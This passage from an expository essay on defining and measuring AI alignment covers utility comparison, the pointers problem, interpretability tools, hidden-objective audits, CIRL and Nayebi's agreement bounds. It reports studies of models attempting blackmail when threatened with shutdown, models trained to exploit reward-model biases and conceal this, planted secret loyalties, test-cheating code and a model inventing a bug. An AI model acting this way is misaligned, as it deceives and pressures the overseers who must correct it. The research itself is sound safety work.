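If H's and A's objectives are internal states of each, one might try to compare those states directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Economists have tried to compare different people's satisfactions in this way. Programmers have faced the related problem of keeping an agent's goal intact when its model of the world changes, and neuroscientists have compared brain scans with the activity of artificial neural networks.

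### How much does each agent care?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no meaning to the claim that a lost parcel is twice as bad for H as for A. Economists argued about such comparisons between people long before anyone applied them to machines. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes a favourite argument for progressive income tax. The more money a person has, the less an extra dollar is worth to them, so a dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor, and moving it from rich to poor raises total utility. Lionel Robbins objected that the premise is about one person at different incomes, while the conclusion compares two people. He held that such a comparison involves an ethical judgement.

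John Harsanyi thought that Robbins and other sceptics had exaggerated the difficulty. His *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who has a spare concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this requires comparing utility differences (how much each friend would gain), but not utility levels (how well off each friend is overall). Adding H's utility to A's also requires comparable differences, but the two scales can have different zero points.

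Harsanyi proposes that a person's utility depends on that person's situation and on psychological characteristics that come from genes, education and experience:

utility of person i = V(i's situation, i's characteristics).

The function V represents the laws of human psychology, so it is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V exactly, and our estimates will often be wrong, especially for people whose backgrounds differ from ours. But Harsanyi argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of an obscure art form enjoy it as much as they claim.

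A delivery machine is a harder case than the art lovers, because nobody has found laws that cover both a driver and a neural network. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons between people using a natural unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This unit is useful for a machine only if the machine can be happy.

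We can impose a common unit of utility on two agents even if we can't discover one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways to do this. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size for each agent. Variance normalisation divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, so that the variance (the average squared distance from the agent's mean utility) is the same for each agent.

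The two methods can lead to different joint choices. Suppose H and A share a van, must agree on a timetable, and choose the one with the highest sum of normalised utilities.

| Timetable | H's utility | A's utility | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Morning | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Evening | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
| Night | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

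Both agents' utilities have a range of 10, so range normalisation divides them all by 10, and dawn wins. The standard deviation is 5 for H's utilities but only 4.06 for A's, because A is nearly indifferent among three of the timetables. Variance normalisation therefore gives more weight to A's strong preference for the evening, and evening wins.

The result also depends on which options we list. Night is no better than dawn for either agent, so there is never a reason to pick it. But if we delete it and normalise by variance again, dawn scores 2.34 and evening 2.22, so the choice switches to dawn. "Statistical normalization methods" recommends normalising across all the decisions an agent might face, partly because normalising each one separately can produce circular recommendations. Each decision is weighted by its probability, which someone has to supply.

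The paper is mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and it treats each theory much as we have treated an agent. It argues against range normalisation with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Under range normalisation, the two theories have equal ranges, so one lie is as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and this would still hold if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

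The paper tentatively favours variance because it best captures the idea that equally credible theories should have an equal say. This is an argument from fairness, and it doesn't establish how much anyone cares. H may also see no reason to give a delivery machine an equal say.

Judging A by H's standard requires only H's utilities. A common scale is necessary when H and A have to compromise, or when a score adds their payoffs, as some scores for games do.

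### Values in someone else's vocabulary

Two utility functions on the same scale can't be compared unless they are about the same things. Worley encountered this problem when he found that A cannot rank H's private thoughts. A single agent can also face it if it changes its beliefs about what the world is made of.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model, atoms may not appear in its new ontology, and the goal would then have no definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

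His remedy is to translate each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state is then its expected value under the old utility function. To choose the translation, he also constructs one in the reverse direction and requires each model to nearly reproduce the other's predictions through the translations. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

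De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A computer search found this translation:

| New location | Old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second location |
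|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants the right-hand end, which de Blanc considers the intuitive answer. The last column adds a goal he didn't test, for which the translation gives the middle location half the value. Whether that is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second location. If the agent was meant to guard a doorway, the location with the doorway should get all the value. The translation can't account for this because it uses only the two models' predictions.

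De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, so that it would still apply after any change of model. He finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world outside the agent, and the agent may learn to manipulate its inputs.

The same problem arises when H has one model of the world and A has a better one. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One of these worlds contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. He would rank it about as high as a world without the genocide, although he would much prefer the world without it. He values a latent variable, meaning something in his model of the world that he has to infer because he can't observe it directly.

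*The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI that learned only from such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value. It would ignore suffering that nobody can see. The same problem arises when H wants the vase inside a parcel to arrive intact but sees only the box. A machine that learns from H's ratings could get equally good ratings by protecting the vase or by replacing dented boxes.

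A needs a pointer, a way to find in its own model the thing that H's concept refers to. A's model may not contain it. For example, H might want A to treat customers fairly, while A predicts every delivery accurately with a model that has no variable for fairness. Even if A's model represents the vase, H's ratings may still lead A to pursue undented boxes.

### Inferring what someone has noticed

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when an observer and the person they observe use different concepts to understand the world. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that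 she prefers fast food.

The experiment used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue blocks prevent movement, but some have light blue notches that people can walk through. There were four kinds of simulated walker, which either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow. Each walked through three mazes. In two of the mazes, a walker who didn't understand the notches couldn't reach the pink goal.

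Rane and colleagues compared two forms of inverse reinforcement learning. One inferred only the walker's rewards and assumed the walker understood the maze. The other jointly inferred the rewards and whether the walker understood the notches. They also asked 100 people to watch the walks and judge whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred pink.

| Walker | People who inferred the preference correctly |
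|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

The methods differed most on the last kind of walker, who reached pink in only one maze out of three. The reward-only method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, as most people did. Across the four kinds of walker, people's judgements about rewards correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method. Each correlation is based on only four data points, so the pattern of errors is better evidence than the difference between the correlations.

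The task was also easier than real life. The researchers built only one possible misunderstanding into the joint method. Participants read in the instructions that notches can be hard to see and that walkers may not be paying attention to them. Someone watching H drive to the closed bridge would have to think of the possible misunderstanding on their own. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded model like theirs would be inadequate in the real world, where a person might have failed to notice any of countless things.

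### Patterns with no units in common

Brain scans and network activity can't be matched point by point, because no site in a brain corresponds to any particular unit in a network. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, compares distances instead. Researchers show both systems the same stimuli, measure how far apart the resulting activity patterns are within each system, and check whether the two sets of distances agree.

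Suppose we record two sites in H's brain and three units in A while each considers the three possible outcomes for a parcel.

| Outcome | H's two sites | A's three units |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Late | 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Lost | 9, 12 | 0, 4, 1 |

In H, the distance from on time to late is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The full matrices of distances are:

| | H: on time | H: late | H: lost | A: on time | A: late | A: lost |
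|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Late | 5 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Lost | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The three distances are 5, 15 and 10 in H, and 3, 5 and 4 in A. The correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, so by this measure the two systems have the same structure.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same recordings. We first subtract each site's or unit's average activity across the outcomes. Then, for each pair of outcomes, including each outcome paired with itself, we multiply the two activity patterns entry by entry and add up the products.

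| Pair of outcomes | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| On time, on time | 44.44 | 5.78 |
| Late, late | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Lost, lost | 69.44 | 8.11 |
| On time, late | 11.11 | −0.22 |
| On time, lost | −55.56 | −5.56 |
| Late, lost | −13.89 | −2.56 |

These numbers fill a three-by-three matrix for each system, K for H and L for A, in which the last three rows each appear twice. CKA is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

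which is 1 if the matrices are proportional. Here it is 1,511 / (116.7 × 13.5), or about 0.96. It falls short of 1 because H's three patterns lie on a straight line and A's form a triangle. The two methods thus disagree slightly about whether the systems match, and neither is simply the correct one.

Changde Du and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2025, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They repeatedly gave language models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to place each object on a map with 66 dimensions. They found that the map grouped objects in ways that resembled human judgements, and that it was related to activity in several brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. But they derived the map from the models' answers, so the similarity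 to humans is partly a similarity in behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether large models are converging on one way of representing the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that they are, because larger and better models of images and of text increasingly place the same items close together. The agreement was still low, with the best match between a language model and a vision model scoring about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference, and acknowledge that images and text may carry different information.

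Size alone can also inflate some measures. Suppose two networks, each with 100,000 independent units, respond at random to the same 20 pictures. Within each network, all pairs of pictures will be about equally far apart. The two matrices will therefore be nearly proportional, and uncorrected CKA will be close to 1, even though neither network has learned anything. A rising score is weak evidence of convergence until someone compares it with the score networks of the same size would get by chance.

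A more basic limit for alignment is that two agents can have identical representations and opposite rewards. Suppose A's patterns are identical to H's, so both methods give a score of 1. If H's reward is minus the activity at the first site, H gets 0 when the parcel is on time, −3 when it is late and −9 when it is lost. If A's reward is the activity itself, A gets 0, 3 and 9, and would rather lose the parcel than deliver it. Recording the rewards themselves doesn't help, because H's rewards are the same distances apart as A's, and both methods compare only such relations.

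### Is the same causal role enough?

Functionalists would reply that comparing patterns leaves out the causal role of each state, which matters most. The thought of a lost parcel drives the reversed A to try to lose it and H to try to prevent the loss, so the roles differ however well the patterns match. If two states did have the same role, functionalists would count them as the same kind of state.

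It is difficult to decide how finely to describe a mental state's causal role. Block argues that functionalism tends to be either too strict, excluding creatures that have minds but differ from us, or too permissive, including things that have none. To illustrate the second problem, he imagines a rich man who manipulates Bolivia's economy until its transactions have the same causal structure as a person's mental states. The same difficulty arises with delivery machines. No machine shares H's desire for punctual parcels if the desire is defined by everything it does in H, such as making H irritable, but even a conveyor belt shares it if the definition includes only a tendency to bring about punctual parcels.

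Another objection is that a state's role may leave out how the state feels, as Block's crew of little men illustrates. That matters if H cares whether A suffers, or if we want to use Ng's unit of happiness.

Another objection, specific to alignment, is that two agents can have functionally identical desires and still conflict. If A is a perfect functional copy of H and each wants the van for itself, their desires have exactly the same causal role, but they compete for the one van. The two drivers in the prisoner's dilemma could likewise be functionally identical. For their objectives to agree, the desires must also concern the same thing in the world, which raises the problem of pointers again.

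Even where it is right to compare the roles of internal states, we can't identify those roles from recordings alone. We have to change a state and see what else changes.

### A workspace inside language models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a study of its Claude models, made many such changes. It drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The paper gives the example of a person reading a sentence, who can access a mental image but not the circuits that adjust their posture.

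*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a similar division. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in a model's vocabulary a direction in the model's internal activity. On average over 1,000 texts, activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. At any moment, the lens lists words the model is disposed to say, though it may never say them. The J-space is the paper's name for the part of the activity made up of a few of these directions.

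In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". To see whether the J-space was special, they split the model's representation of each concept into parts inside and outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

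| What they exchanged | How often the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions alone | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part of the concept outside it | 5% |

Other tests showed that the model could load a concept into the J-space on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had "orange" at the top of its lens output. The J-space also had limited capacity. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six appeared there at a time.

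Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the whole architecture of a global workspace. The brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while the broadcasting they found occurs within a single forward pass. They also take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the study changed partly in response to their queries.

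These findings concern which concepts a model is using, and a concept can be active for many reasons. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. The lens alone also doesn't distinguish detecting a deception from planning one. The word "fake" appeared both when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had given it invented search results and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and report it as real.

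A test involving blackmail comes closer to measuring an objective. Sonnet 4.5 could read company emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. As it read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

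This is causal evidence that the model's belief about being tested affected its choice. It doesn't identify a single objective behind all the runs, since the model still declined in 93% of them, often giving the reason that blackmail is wrong. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" also appeared in the lens for the unaltered model, which never acted on them.

### Searching for planted objectives

To test whether inspection can reveal a model's objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues made one by training a language model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers in training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

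Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective. They used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. The successful teams had access to both the network and its training data, so the result doesn't show whether inspecting the network alone would have been enough.

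Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a model without the planted objective. The logit lens, an older method, found neither word in the two cases they report for the misaligned model, which suggests that the results depend on the tool.

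But the words identify only a topic, not the model's stance on it. A model trained to resist the biases of reward models might also have "reward" and "bias" in its lens, and the comparison didn't include such a model. A second experiment strengthens this concern. It used a model that was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its lens on ordinary coding requests, and they were already there after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning began.

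In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested inspection on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a bias against AI regulation. They planted each one by training models either on examples of it or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

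The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each model went through 16 runs with each set of tools.

| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
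| None | 35.5% |
| Prompts that make the model continue raw text, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make it write the user's side of a chat, written the same way | 53.2% |
| Openings that force it to begin its answer with given words, written the same way | 51.6% |
| Changing its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change the model's input. Tools that inspect or alter its internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

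Inspection made a large difference in some cases. On one model with the bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 through chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a second network trained to describe internal activity in words. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 each.

In other cases the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better, so these success rates depend on Haiku 4.5 as well as the tools.

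Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small, interpretable part of a network, whereas an objective that emerged gradually could be spread more widely. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as other automatic processing does.

AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behavior, because all 56 of its models have one. The worst tool in the table, which steers models towards honesty, suggests that this could happen. The steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

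## Can alignment be defined as reaching agreement through interaction?

A designer could build A to pursue H's objective from the start and to learn what that objective is while working with H, rather than search a finished machine for its objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this as a formal definition of the alignment problem. In a more recent proposal, people and machines exchange estimates and count as aligned once the estimates nearly match.

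### One reward function that only H knows

Inverse reinforcement learning alone is a poor way to make a machine helpful. If A infers a reward function from watching H's morning routine and adopts it as its own, A will try to get coffee for itself rather than for H. The method also assumes that H acts efficiently, as if A weren't there, but H might do better by slowing down to show A where the spare coffee is.

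Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, like a Markov decision process, plus a set of possible reward parameters θ. It runs as follows:

1. A random draw fixes the starting state and θ. Both agents know the probabilities of this draw, but only H sees θ.
2. Both agents see the current state s and choose their actions, a_H and a_A.
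3. Each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ).
4. The state changes, and the agents return to step 2.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because both agents earn the same reward, H has an incentive to teach and A to learn, without separate rewards for teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and A's belief about θ.

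In their example, H and A make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to H and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. H goes first and makes two items. A then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose A expects H to make whatever earns the most on H's own turn, and θ is 0.49, so H very slightly prefers staples.

| H makes | Worth to H | A's average estimate of θ | A makes | Worth to H | Total |
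|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples is the better move on H's own turn, but it leads A to overestimate how much H prefers staples. By making one of each, H corrects this, giving up 0.02 on that turn and gaining 4.1 from what A makes next. Making one of each leads to a total of 51 and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), so H should make one of each once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, H should switch to two paperclips above 51/92. Averaged over all values of θ, this teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people with a clear preference can show it by acting on it.

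Teaching also helped in a simulated navigation task. A simulated H steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find high rewards on its own. An H who only maximised reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An H who chose an instructive route visited other rewarding areas too. The robot had lower regret after the instructive routes, across 500 random reward functions.

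People may find it difficult to teach a robot optimally. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that they have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so an ordinary demonstration could be easier.

### When A has the wrong idea of H

In CIRL, both agents receive H's reward, so their objectives agree by assumption. Only A's knowledge of that reward varies, so A can be mistaken about H's objective but cannot have a different one.

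A mistake can still lead to a much worse outcome for H. Suppose θ is 0.9, but H makes two staples because the paperclip wire has run out, and A doesn't know this. A concludes that H prefers staples and makes 90 of them. They are worth 9 to H, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

A wrong prior (the probabilities A assigns before it sees any evidence) can be worse. If A's prior assigns zero probability to values of θ above 0.5, no demonstration can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. If A allows for errors by H, it will treat every pair of paperclips H makes as a mistake.

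One reply is to give A a model of H that allows for more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected H to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best route.

Another reply is to consider more possible values of θ, but this makes the game harder to solve. The original method searches over complete plans for H, each of which specifies an action for every value of θ. With three actions and ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans for a single step, and with 20 values there are about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the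 fact that H already has all the information. Its method also works without assuming that H is rational.

Someone still has to supply a model of how H actually behaves, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that H's behaviour alone cannot establish which model is right. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes that recent work on cooperating with imperfect partners assumed the learner already knew the human's reward function. A real assistant would have to learn the reward function and the human's imperfections together.

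Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a coordination problem. Their solution assumes that both agents follow a policy agreed in advance, so if H makes one of each to mean "roughly equal", A has to interpret it that way. They call this assumption clearly infeasible in reality.

CIRL leaves open whether a given machine has the payoff the game assigns to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that AI misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information, because if we could write down the right reward function, we could program it into the machine. But a trained machine may not pursue the function its designers wrote. CIRL specifies a machine worth building, and H would need some other way to check that A meets the specification.

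### How honest agents come to agree

The other approach builds on a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two rational agents start with the same prior and then learn different things. If their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

To see how a conversation can produce this, let f be 1 if the bridge is a good route today and 0 if it isn't. There are four equally likely situations, and each agent can tell only some of them apart.

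| Situation | f | What H can tell | What A can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | it is 1 or 2 | it is not 4 |
| 2 | 0 | it is 1 or 2 | it is not 4 |
| 3 | 0 | it is 3 or 4 | it is not 4 |
| 4 | 1 | it is 3 or 4 | it is 4 |

Suppose the true situation is 2. H's estimate of f is 1/2 and A's is 1/3.

1. H reports 1/2. A learns nothing, because H would report 1/2 in any situation.
2. A reports 1/3. H can now rule out situation 4, in which A would have reported 1. H's estimate is still 1/2.
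3. H reports 1/2 again. A can now rule out situation 3, in which H, having excluded 4, would have reported 0. A's estimate rises to 1/2.

The agents agree even though neither described what it had observed. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much they know. He recalls conjecturing earlier that agents might have to exchange nearly everything they know even to agree approximately.

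The common prior is essential. Suppose A's prior for the four situations is 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, while H still considers them equally likely, and each knows the other's prior. The same conversation rules out situations 3 and 4. A and H then have the same information but still disagree, with H estimating 1/2 and A estimating 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

### Nayebi's definition

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work to many objectives and many agents who need not share a prior. Nayebi calls the result ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement. M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and N is the number of agents, both people and machines. ε is the largest acceptable gap between two agents' estimates, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger gap.

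Each objective j has a function f_j that gives every state a value from 0 to 1. Agents i and k agree about it if

P(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε_j) > 1 − δ_j,

where E_i[f_j] is agent i's estimate after the conversation. Alignment requires this for every objective and every pair of agents. The condition makes sense whatever the agents' priors are, because it compares only their final estimates. A separate number, ν, measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the differences between them. In the bridge example, ν is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3.

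Nayebi's protocol deals with one objective at a time:

1. The agents send their current estimates around a network until everyone has heard from everyone else.
2. Each agent rules out the states that the messages exclude.
3. An algorithm looks for a single prior that would account for all the agents' current beliefs. If there isn't one, the agents return to step 1.
4. Once there is one, all the agents adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method until their estimates are close enough.

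Nayebi argues that as long as agents disagree, one of them soon receives a surprising message and can rule something out. If there are D states, each of the N agents can do this fewer than D times, and each time takes on the order of N messages. The agents should therefore find a common prior after about N²D messages.

That argument seems to need a further assumption, because it fails for the bridge example with different priors. Once H and A have both narrowed the situation to 1 or 2, each can predict the other's next message exactly, yet their estimates remain 0.5 and 0.8. No single prior accounts for both beliefs, so the protocol would repeat its first three steps forever. Agreement would be guaranteed if the agents' combined information always identified the true state and their messages revealed it. Alternatively, A could adopt H's prior, but nothing A has learned gives it a reason to.

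### What agreement costs

Nayebi's most general lower bound applies to every possible protocol. For some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

His upper bound, for the protocol above, is on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²) messages.

The large exponents come from dividing up the allowed probability of failure. To keep the total at δ, each objective gets δ/M, which the pairs of agents must then share. The amount of interaction required rises with the inverse square of the allowed probability, so each division increases it sharply.

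The formulas leave out constant factors. The table sets these to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms, D = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, so only the comparisons between rows mean much.

| Objectives | Agents | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 2 | 133 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 332 | 100 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 3,322 | 100 trillion |

Ten times as many objectives require at least ten times as much communication, and at most about a thousand times as much. Going from two agents to ten multiplies the lower bound by 25 and the upper bound by almost 80,000. Nayebi says the two bounds closely match for some kinds of protocol, up to polynomial terms, but those terms make a very large difference here. He has also suggested that the number of agents matters less than the formula implies, because people mostly need machines to agree with them, not with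 other machines.

He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The lower bound supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomical. A million objectives would require at least a million times the resources of one, which might be feasible. But if every state of the world needed its own objective, a world with 100 yes-or-no features would need about 10³⁰ objectives.

Under stricter assumptions, the number of states matters too. Suppose each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by only a limited factor, and the agents first build a common prior in a way that Nayebi specifies. The lower bound is then on the order of

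M · N² · [D · ν + log(1/ε)] bits.

With ν = 0.3, the lower bound in the first row of the table rises from 13 to about 1,200.

### Agents with limited computing power

These results assume agents that reason perfectly, send honest messages and know which states the others can tell apart. Nayebi defends this idealisation by arguing that if agreement is hard for such agents, it must be harder for real people and machines. But his lower bounds show only that some problems are hard, and real objectives may have a structure that makes agreement easier. Nayebi recommends protocols that exploit such structure.

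Nayebi also considers agents that can't calculate their estimates exactly and have to sample possible states. For two such agents whose priors differ only on a very rare state, some problems require a number of samples that grows exponentially with D. With 20 states, e²⁰ is about 485 million. From this and the preceding bound, he concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and that testing should concentrate on the states where safety matters most.

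The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion requires another step. If the priors differ by e⁻²⁰ in total, the agents' initial estimates can differ by at most half of that, or about one part in a billion, which is too small to violate any realistic ε. The rare state becomes a problem if A's policy steers toward it, as the policy trained on Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward went to the one spot where the reward was wrong.

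Nayebi considers two agents with limited computing power who share a prior and have one objective, with ε = δ = 1/2. An outside observer must also find it hard to distinguish their conversation from one between perfect reasoners. For this case, Nayebi calculates about 10^(10^13.28) computational steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This figure comes from an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

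### How the proposal has changed

The first version of the paper (Nayebi, 2025) starts with the upper bound, then discusses a lower bound together with a protocol in which agents send rough messages such as "high", "medium" or "low". The 2026 version puts the lower bounds first and draws stronger conclusions from them about the limits of alignment.

One reader objected that communication may be easier than the bounds suggest. A language model's training data already contains roughly 10¹⁵ bits, so if human values can be deduced from that data, people would need to send only enough to identify those values. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but pointed out that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points are fair, since the theorem counts bits without accounting for how hard each one is to obtain.

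Nayebi himself responds to the bounds by keeping the list of objectives short. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Another reader doubted that a strict order would work, because an agent that is never certain about its first priority might never get to the others. Nayebi answered that the first four are checks on the next step and don't depend on long-range predictions.

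### Agreement about what?

In Nayebi's condition, every agent estimates the same function f_j. Agents disagree about which state they are in, but the condition doesn't involve what any of them wants. Suppose H's utility is f and A's is 1 − f. If both estimate f at 0.9 for the bridge, they agree perfectly, but H will want to take the bridge and A will want to avoid it.

The agreed estimate can also be wrong. Suppose f is 1 if customers have received their parcels, and H and A share a prior under which a scanned tag means a 95% chance of delivery. After the day's scans, both estimate f at 0.95, so they agree without exchanging any messages, even if every parcel is still on the van. Both are then wrong about the parcels although they model each other perfectly, unlike in the counterexample to Worley's Statement 5, where each agent had a false model of the other.

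Nayebi points out that f_j can also indicate which action is optimal for a given utility function, so that the agents agree about what to do as well as about the facts. But this agreement still concerns A's estimate, not its behaviour. A could agree that the main road is best by H's standard and still take the shortcut. Zhou and Ackerman found a gap between models' rankings and their efforts, which is evidence that this can happen in practice.

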